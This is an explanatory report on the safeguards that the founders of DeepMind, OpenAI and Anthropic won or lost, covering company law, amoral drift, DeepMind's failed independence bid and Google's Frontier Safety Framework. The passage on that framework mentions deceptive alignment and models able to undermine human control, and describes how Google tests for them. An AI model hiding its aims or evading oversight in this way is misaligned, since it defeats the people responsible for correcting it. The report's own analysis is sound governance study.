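# What safety-minded founders and executives secured at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and what survived

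## What did the founders fear, and what safeguards could they ask for?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015, and Anthropic in the same city in 2021. Their founders expected something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and several of them said early on that it could end in catastrophe. So they looked for safeguards, meaning arrangements that would bind their own companies and were meant to keep profit from overriding safety: an ethics board, a nonprofit parent, a cap on what investors could earn, a trust that elects directors, and written promises about when to stop.

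### What each group feared

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, who came from charity and policy work. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Suleyman's worry, as he later described it in *The Coming Wave* (2023), was more about misuse. He feared that cheap and powerful tools would reach too many people, or that a surveillance state would emerge to control those tools. All three signed the one-sentence public statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

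OpenAI's first chairmen were Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, an engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who left Google to join, led the work. In a blog post some months before the founding, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The group also worried about who would control it. In a September 2017 email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that Musk feared Hassabis might create one. He warned Musk that the structure under discussion would let Musk become the dictator, and asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation.

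Doubts about sincerity therefore began inside OpenAI, soon after its founding. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of betraying the nonprofit mission, though by then Musk owned a rival. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises the question of whether the founders were ever truly committed to safe development but does not answer it.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. The founders reasoned that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the company's trust. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei sorted the dangers into five groups, as listed in Dubach's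 *Two Anthropics*: misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), misuse by individuals, misuse by states, economic disruption and indirect effects.

Anthropic's founders also hold that safety and commercial success go together, because only a company at the front of the field can set the field's standards. This belief suits their commercial interests, though it may still be true. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Companies are unlikely to write candidly about extinction in a prospectus, but they do use it to tell investors what they might do with the money they raise.

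### Why they needed other people's money

The founders needed these safeguards mostly because computing cost too much for them to fund the work themselves. Training AI systems of this kind takes huge amounts of data and huge numbers of specialised chips, and the people who know how to build such systems are scarce. OpenAI started on donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that, as Musk stepped away, the other founders concluded they could not compete without far more capital. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, much of it apparently as credit for its own cloud computing. Microsoft therefore also ran the servers OpenAI used, and Altman once conceded to an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop without them.

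DeepMind's founders dealt with the same problem by selling to Google. Anthropic took large sums from Google and Amazon. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

Startups also need to pay staff, but they seldom have the cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay in shares. A sale of employee shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees who hold shares like these want the company to grow, whatever they think about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

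### What company law has to offer

A director's fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act for a defined beneficiary. In an ordinary American corporation, the beneficiaries are the shareholders, who elect the board and can sue it. Judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, so a board has a fair amount of room to be cautious in daily business. It has much less when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. In his view, even directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public square would have breached their duty by turning down a price so far above their advisers' valuation.

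A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and usually only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, does not let donors bring such a suit. A nonprofit can also control a business, so that investors put money into the business without choosing who runs it, as has been the case at OpenAI.

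Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic was founded as a PBC, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025.

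Members of the public get no rights from any of this. Directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, and a board satisfies the balancing duty if its decision is informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its own rules say otherwise. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is a $2 billion stake. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so stockholders with $2 million of its shares between them can now sue, though the board still has to meet only the same lenient standard.

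In practice, PBC status permits a board to spend money on safety and protects it from stockholders who object, but does very little to make a board act if it has lost interest. The status is also not especially hard to alter. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers* (2019) required the votes of two-thirds of the stock before an ordinary company could become a PBC. The current subchapter sets no special threshold, so the general rules for amending a certificate apply. Companies can also reword the benefit itself. In its 2021 certificate, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is "the long-term benefit of humanity".

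### Three kinds of safeguard

Out of these materials the founders could ask for a say over who decides, over who profits, or over what the company promises.

Boards, trusts and special classes of shares settle who decides. The people who hold the power can use it without going to court, so a nonprofit or trust with the right to remove directors can just remove them. The difficulty comes when those people do nothing. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can then step in. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect most of the company's directors, has no beneficiaries who could complain. Morley and colleagues explained that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders may enforce the trust agreement. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but are unlikely to sue trustees who approve something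 unsafe and lucrative.

Different parties have the power to change such arrangements at each company. DeepMind is a subsidiary, so Google can change anything a contract does not fix. Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision that Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call a "kill switch". OpenAI has to deal with the attorneys general, with whom it reached an agreement on its restructuring in October 2025. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to modify that agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing.

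Profit caps and nonprofit stakes determine who receives the profits. Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure, investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with the excess going to the nonprofit. At that maximum, the cap on Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have taken effect at $1.3 trillion. Terms like these are written into contracts and share certificates, so the parties can enforce them and, if they all agree, change them. The public is represented only where a charity's assets are at stake, by an attorney general.

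Charters, safety policies and limits on use are promises. They are the easiest safeguards to make and to withdraw, since the company that wrote them can usually revise them without asking anyone. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it had no legal force, as ABC News notes. If a company breaks its word, outsiders can embarrass it and staff can leave. Courts can get involved when the promise is part of a contract or an agreement with a public authority, such as the one California's attorney general made in 2025 covering some of OpenAI's commitments.

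### Amoral drift

There is a well-developed argument in corporate law that none of this will last. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Hart and Zingales (2017), gives a simple model of it. A company can operate cleanly, earning $100 and harming nobody, or dirtily, earning $150 and doing $60 of damage to other people. Society is better off with the clean option, by $100 to $90. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight λ, between 0 and 1, votes for clean if 100 > 150 − 60λ, that is, if λ > 5/6.

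Even if most shareholders are that scrupulous, a bidder who cares only about money can still get the company. The bidder offers, say, $120 and announces that anyone who holds out will have to sell afterwards for $110. Each small shareholder sees that their few shares won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and takes the better price. The bidder then switches the company to dirty work and makes $30. Nobody does the reverse, because a benefactor who paid $150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would lose $50. Boards that expect a bid from someone who cares only about money therefore have reason to switch to dirty work first. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift".

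The economists say American courts and takeover defences have largely closed that route. The remaining pressure comes from many boards' belief, which the economists consider mistaken, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. OpenAI and the young Anthropic had no scattered public shareholders, so the argument needed a different mechanism.

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. OpenAI's investors had no formal say, but Microsoft could offer Altman and the staff jobs. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued afterwards that such hiring comes close to buying the company without paying its shareholders, a point Matteo Gatti repeats in his Jotwell review of Tallarita's article. Tallarita also expects investors to favor firms that leave more room for profit, so a company with perfectly binding safeguards would struggle to raise capital.

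*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends this to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and cloud suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can sell if they dislike a decision, superstakeholders can shut the company down. If that is right, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong group. The chapter's account of events inside OpenAI is explicitly speculative, and employees may have wanted Altman back for reasons other than money, but they had leverage whatever their motives.

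Drift can also happen when everyone acts in good conscience. Hart and Zingales consider two competitors, one of them already dirty. If the clean firm stays clean, it loses the market and the dirty firm does a great deal of damage. If the clean firm goes dirty too, it may do less damage and make money. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Anthropic's case for building frontier models at all, as Dubach tells it, rests on similar reasoning: if careful labs hold back, careless ones set the pace. A founder could sincerely use that reasoning to give up one safeguard after another.

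The reply is that special structures can resist. Hart and Zingales list several, including shares with extra votes, boards that choose their own successors, and a charitable foundation that owns a large block of the company, as at the brewer Carlsberg. They had doubts about benefit corporations because a mission statement is hard to enforce in court. Foundation ownership, which is more common in Europe than in America, has the most encouraging record. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research that found such firms reasonably profitable and apparently good for society. But that record may not apply to AI companies, which, unlike a brewer, need hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders and staff whom every rival is trying to hire.

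Other remedies change the financial incentives directly. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals, or issue debt that converts into shares if it abandons its mission. But safety is hard to measure, a grant that pays out after three years can't reflect a disaster that happens in year twenty, and few investors want such debt. Tallarita, quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), thinks that the best hope for private governance is "to strike an alliance with the profit motive", and that governments will eventually have to deal with the catastrophic risks.

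Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which the guardians of a mission do too much, and they use an ice-cream maker as their example. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly", and Stokel-Walker distinguishes having the legal right to intervene from using it. So there are three things to ask about each safeguard: whether it existed on paper, whether anyone used it, and whether it held when upholding it required a sacrifice.

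When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors used that power, announcing over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their holdings in Unilever, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, about a year after the announcement and more than twenty years after agreeing to the safeguard, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

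## What did DeepMind's founders get from Google, and why did they not win independence?

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they asked for an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use of their technology, and Google agreed to both. From 2015 they asked for much more, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google discussed these requests with them for years, then ended the talks in April 2021.

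### Three bidders

DeepMind started in an attic in Bloomsbury with £2 million of investment, including £1.4 million from the Silicon Valley billionaire Peter Thiel. Much of what the public knows about the sale comes from *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis refused several requests for an interview. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not have to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games.

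Facebook offered more money than Google, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, a DeepMind investor, also tried to buy the company and came to dislike Hassabis after losing to Google. Musk may have helped bring Google in by bragging about his investment to Google co-founder Larry Page.

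Reports differ on what Google paid for DeepMind. The Guardian gave £400 million in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). Hodson gives $600 million, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* gives more than $600 million. These figures are fairly close, since £400 million was roughly $660 million at the exchange rate of early 2014. Another reported figure, $500 million, looks low. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%.

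It is unclear how much the safeguards influenced the choice of buyer. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly for the computing power it could credibly promise, and adds that sources conflict over which offer promised more autonomy. Hassabis later gave as another reason that Google, unlike Facebook, readily accepted DeepMind's ethical limits. In 2023, Suleyman told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the founders had made the ethics and safety board "a condition of the acquisition". They turned down a higher bid, so they clearly wanted something besides money. But Google could supply computing power immediately, while the safeguards were promises about technology that did not yet exist.

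Google simply promised to bar military use, though it has since loosened its limits on such work. The board took longer to set up.

### A confidential board

The public first heard of the ethics board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Late in 2014, months after Google had taken ownership, Hassabis was still setting up the board, according to an MIT Technology Review profile cited by 9to5Google. So the founders handed over the company before the board meant to protect its mission existed. If Google had delayed setting it up, they could have complained or resigned but not taken the company back.

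In January 2016, at the press conference announcing that DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten a high-level human Go player, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would make anything about the board public. He said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was internal and therefore confidential, and that its purpose for the moment was "to educate the people on that board as to the issues". He added that nothing major enough to announce had come up. The Guardian asked about the board for three years, and this was the only on-the-record answer it got. DeepMind would not say who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had ever officially met.

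There are decent reasons for secrecy, since members of such a board hear about unreleased research and may speak more frankly in private. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the board is doing anything, and what Hassabis described two years after the sale sounded more like a discussion group than an oversight body. The board evidently did not reassure OpenAI's founders, who set up their own laboratory in December 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control AGI.

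The public also learned little about how the board ended. Hodson wrote about it in the present tense in 2019, but by 2021 reports on DeepMind's future oversight named a different body. Around the start of 2023, an interviewer asked Hassabis to confirm or deny that the original board existed. He said he couldn't because it was all confidential, and that DeepMind's ethics structure had "evolved" since the sale. Suleyman called the board a first step, after which the founders tried to spin DeepMind out altogether. The board may have lapsed because they neglected it while pursuing this stronger safeguard.

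### The agreement about AGI

Hodson also reported a previously undisclosed contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the deal, senior London barristers drafted it, and Google and DeepMind signed it in the year before the sale. It gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over the company's intellectual property. The same person said this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

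As described here, the agreement promised the board unusual power, because it would have controlled the technology, while most ethics boards only give advice. Later accounts made the agreement sound even stronger. The Verge's 2021 summary said the board would own any AGI that DeepMind created, whereas Hodson had written that the board would control it. Ownership would let a board sell or license the technology, while control might only let it decide how others use it.

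Even in Hodson's version, the agreement would have been hard to rely on, partly because it depended on the meaning of AGI. Google could have used DeepMind's research in search, phones and data centres for years without triggering the board's control. If the two sides then disagreed about whether a system counted as AGI, someone would have had to decide without a test that researchers agreed on.

Enforcement was another difficulty. Google owned DeepMind after the sale, so if the two companies were the only parties to the contract, Google could in principle have had DeepMind agree to change it. The contract would have been much stronger if the founders or the board's members could sue in their own names, but Hodson's sources did not describe any such right.

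The board was also limited because the founders sat on it. It might have protected DeepMind from Google, but it was a weak check on the founders, who had their own reasons for wanting to reach AGI first. Mallaby told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

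The founders spent years asking for a new structure, which suggests they were not satisfied with the agreement. They would have had less reason to ask if they already had firm legal control over AGI. They may have thought the contract was sound but too narrow, since it did not cover the many powerful systems that would come before AGI.

### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which held Google and several of its ventures as separate businesses. This gave DeepMind's founders an opening to seek independence, because a laboratory that became a separate company could have its own board. Inside DeepMind the plan was called Project Mario.

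The first proposal was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If either side's three members voted together, they would have needed two of the independents to reach a majority of five. This would have been a big concession for Alphabet, since a company's owner can ordinarily choose all of its directors. But if Alphabet alone could pick and replace the independents, it would soon have regained its majority.

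Later proposals went further. Suleyman described one of them to 80,000 Hours as a "global interest company", which would have had a legal duty to consider all its stakeholders in its decisions. It was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities often use. Such a company normally has no shares, so its members can't sell control to a bidder. They promise to pay a fixed and usually tiny sum if it fails. DeepMind's charter would have contained an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and the company could have spent a large part of its income on scientific and social projects.

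This plan was more radical than a public benefit corporation. Alphabet would have had to give up ownership of a company it had bought and rely on contracts, such as technology licences, for a return on its money.

According to Mallaby's book, as reported by Axios, Hassabis and Suleyman also got LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to let it go. The pledge made a threat to leave more believable, but it was not part of the 2014 sale contract and did not oblige Google to do anything.

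The founders' threat to leave had limits. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered roughly eighteen months of losses at that rate. The founders could resign and take many of their colleagues with them, but not the company's code or computers. Leaving could also be expensive for them personally. Hodson reported in 2019 that the founders and early employees were approaching the date when they could leave with their full payout from the sale, and that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years, according to a source close to the company. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million, but Hodson doubted that money would decide it for him, since he seemed interested in money mainly as a means to his research.

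DeepMind's main strength was its staff. Hodson found that many of them felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company, and Google preferred allowing them some distance to losing them to Facebook or Apple. AlphaGo and its successors also brought Google good publicity while critics were accusing it of invading privacy and spreading fake news. Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic too, and had once said he built Google solely to found an AI company. He gave up the chief executive job in December 2019, during the talks.

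### Two setbacks

While the talks continued, Google took over part of DeepMind. In February 2016 DeepMind had started a health division under Suleyman to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed sensitive hospital records. Suleyman wrote that year that the company would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

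The panel was a small version of the outside oversight the founders wanted for DeepMind. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. When Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, Suleyman reportedly scoffed, though DeepMind's spokesperson had no recollection of this. If the story is right, Suleyman was refusing his own overseers the sort of power that he and his co-founders wanted over Google. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its members had something more radical than a director's powers, because they had no duty of confidentiality and could speak freely in public.

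In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news emerged that it would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals had three days' warning, according to documents that 1843 magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. DeepMind said that everyone had agreed to the change, that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the move did not allow Google to use patient data for other products. Some employees were angry. As far as is known, Google broke no contract, but it had shown that it could reorganise at least the outlying parts of DeepMind when it wanted to.

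The second setback was at Google itself, in the spring of 2019. After what Suleyman called two years of work, Google created an outside council to advise it on AI. Suleyman recalled nine independent members, while *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports eight members and four meetings planned for that year. The members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. Past remarks about gay and transgender people by one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, set off a campaign against the council. Other members resigned, and Google cancelled the council after little more than a week.

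Suleyman thinks the council's collapse killed DeepMind's plan. He told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet's leaders got "cold feet" and expected the same thing to happen to the global interest company. That is quite plausible, since executives who had just watched a powerless council cause such an uproar would have been reluctant to give outsiders real votes. But the talks continued for two years after the collapse, and Suleyman was not at DeepMind for the last part of them, having left in 2019 for a policy job at Google. He also puts much of the blame on the campaigners. Google reportedly gave DeepMind a financial reason for rejecting the plan.

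### Google's answer

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Parmy Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal the following month, and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) summarizes it. The founders had argued that a single corporation should not control the kind of powerful AI they were researching. Google replied that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much it had invested in DeepMind. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of the company's senior executives, would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's future work.

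DeepMind said publicly that it had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years and that it had both "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

Google had a good case for keeping control of DeepMind. It had bought the whole company, at a price that made the early investors rich, and nothing made public about the sale suggests that the founders kept a right to buy it back or leave. Google then covered DeepMind's losses, which were £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019. Those two years alone came to £759 million, nearly twice the reported purchase price. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, about a quarter of what it spent on staff.

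Those losses are hard to interpret because Alphabet was both DeepMind's owner and the customer for these services, so their size depended partly on what one part of the group paid another. DeepMind said in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, which would be worth a lot to a company with millions of servers. Some insiders told Hodson that claims like this were overblown. In any case, Alphabet's directors answer to its shareholders, and would have struggled to explain giving up a laboratory that had cost so much and might soon pay off.

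Axios reports Mallaby's view that Google's money also let DeepMind's scientists pursue basic research with less worry about revenue. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about matters such as advertising. At the time, OpenAI was testing ads and projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026. An independent DeepMind would have had to find that kind of money elsewhere and, whatever its charter said, deal with the investors and cloud suppliers who gained so much influence over OpenAI and Anthropic.

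Still, Google's reply did not address the founders' main worry, that one company would control AGI, which would have applied equally if DeepMind had been profitable. Google could have offered a compromise, such as a few independent directors or a published agreement about who would decide on the release of dangerous systems. The oversight it announced consisted mostly of its own executives.

### When did the founders lose their bargaining power?

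One explanation is that the founders lost their independence when they sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. Before the sale they could turn Google down, and they had at least three interested buyers. Afterwards Google held the shares, and they needed its consent for anything further. On this view, Google kept the talks going for years mainly to stop valuable people from leaving, and spent little on them beyond meeting time and legal fees. The delayed payouts fit this reading, since they made leaving less attractive. Suleyman said something similar in 2023: "in a way DeepMind was never independent".

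The other explanation is that Google might have agreed early on, but changed its mind as AI became more important to its business. In 2015 DeepMind was a research laboratory with little connection to Google's products, Alphabet was experimenting with semi-independent companies, and Page was in charge. As late as 2019, Hodson wrote that Google had not interfered much. By 2021, The Verge noted, Google's executives had repeatedly said that the company's future lay in AI, and reports described pressure on DeepMind to turn its research into products.

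One complication for this second explanation is that Google needed DeepMind's researchers more as AI became more important, which should have given the founders more bargaining power. It probably did on pay, computing and freedom to choose research projects. But Google also had much more to lose by letting DeepMind go, and independence was the one thing the founders could get only if Google accepted that loss. Google ended the talks about a year and a half before ChatGPT set off the commercial race in AI, so that race can't have been the reason, though it would have made Google even less likely to agree. Google DeepMind (2023) announced in April of that year that the laboratory was merging with Google Brain, Google's in-house AI team. By August 2026, Hassabis was moving from chief executive to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

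The evidence favours the first explanation for the founders' legal power and the second for Google's willingness to bargain. Google could have refused at any time after the sale, but it kept talking for a long time, which suggests that it had something to lose by refusing. Without the minutes of those meetings, it is hard to know whether anyone at Alphabet seriously meant to agree.

DeepMind's founders asked for their nine-member board only after they had sold the company, whereas Ben & Jerry's had its independent board written into the terms of its sale. The founders might not have got their board in 2013, before the sale, either. Google was about to pay several hundred million dollars for a company with hardly any revenue and could have refused to share control of it, and Hassabis wanted Google's computers.

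## What say over safety is left at Google DeepMind?

In April 2023, two years after refusing DeepMind independence, Google merged it with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier. Google DeepMind's main work became Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot app and the AI answers in its search engine.

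The merger gave Hassabis more power over Google's AI than he had ever had, but it also tied his laboratory to Google's products. Project Mario, the founders' plan for independence, would now have meant giving away the technology behind Google's main business. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. Hassabis called the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google". But he held his power as an employee, and Pichai could give his job to someone else without breaking any publicly known contract.

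### Who approves a model

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes two of the internal committees that now review Google's AI. Google DeepMind, which builds the models, also approves the release of new ones through its Launch Review forum. The AGI Futures Council, which consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, only advises, giving the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI. In describing the Launch Review forum, Google does not list its members or say how often it has rejected a model.

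Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier described an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, which analysed AGI's risks and recommended safety measures. It worked with a Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group co-chaired by the laboratory's chief operating officer. So Legg still had an official role in safety, but only as an adviser. It is unclear whether the AGI Futures Council replaced his council or works alongside it.

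According to Hodson, the 2014 ethics board would have controlled DeepMind's AGI under a signed contract. Management created the newer committees and can merge or close them. Their members answer to Pichai or, in the case of Alphabet's directors, to shareholders. Internal review does have advantages, because reviewers who work at the company can see and understand unreleased models, and a warning from the AGI Futures Council would reach directors who can dismiss Pichai.

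Outsiders have much less power. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model, and independent testers such as Apollo Research also assessed it. They could tell Google what they found, but Google decided whether to launch. The closest thing to outside enforcement is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly lets them choose what the framework commits them to. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That fine alone would hardly deter Google, which planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI ambitions, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

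### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is its written policy on severe risks from frontier models, which are among the most capable models in existence when a company makes them. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version in May 2024. That version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

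Google has revised its Frontier Safety Framework several times. The February 2025 version also dealt with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and, according to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), extended safety reviews to large deployments inside Google. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added a lower tier of thresholds and stricter security. It was the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in mid-2026, and Google still used its terms in the safety report it published with Gemini 4 Argon that October.

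The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protective measures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover harmful manipulation, AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks. A model crosses the highest research threshold if, at about the same cost, it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities. A lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, covers harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these levels applies to a model so stealthy and so aware of its situation that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

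Google tests each new frontier model against these thresholds before first releasing it to outsiders. In these "early warning evaluations", it tries to give the model the extra tools and computing power that a real attacker might use. It also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, to get a warning before the model reaches it. Updated versions of a model need a full assessment only if Google judges that they are substantially more capable and that this could undermine its earlier conclusion about the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

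When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. This usually means better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy) and measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities. If Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may respond by simply moving the alert threshold. Once a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Google commits to release such a model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

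That is a clear promise, but Google does not identify the governance function. Its three-sentence description of its governance structure names no committee, official or outsider. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack, welcomed the new thresholds and security standard but called the governance description thin and criticised the policy's reliance on internal judgment.

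The promise also applies much more to releasing a model than to building one. For misuse risks, Google requires protective measures "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For the research thresholds, it also requires them for high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, but not for further development. Security conditions apply to further development, but Google can meet them by judging its existing security adequate. It makes no explicit promise to pause training at any threshold.

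### What depends on other companies

Google can take its rivals' behaviour into account when it decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If another public model has similar capabilities and few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also consider its security adequate if it matches other developers' security for similar models. It says some of its measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For the highest research threshold, it recommends exceptional security but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

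This makes some sense, because Google protects nobody by withholding a capability that attackers can get elsewhere for free. But each extra model gives attackers another set of defences to probe, so ten releases that each seem to add little risk could together add a lot. The comparison also lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standard. Hart and Zingales's clean firm faced much the same temptation.

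Google's promise to inform governments about dangerous models is also weak. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where doing so would make frontier AI safer. Google itself decides whether each of those conditions is met.

The research thresholds are especially hard for outsiders to check. A biologist can test whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but the evidence on whether AI is speeding up Google's own research is inside Google. The company says it may use that evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although Google was automating some parts of the work. That may well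 be right, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

### A missing model card

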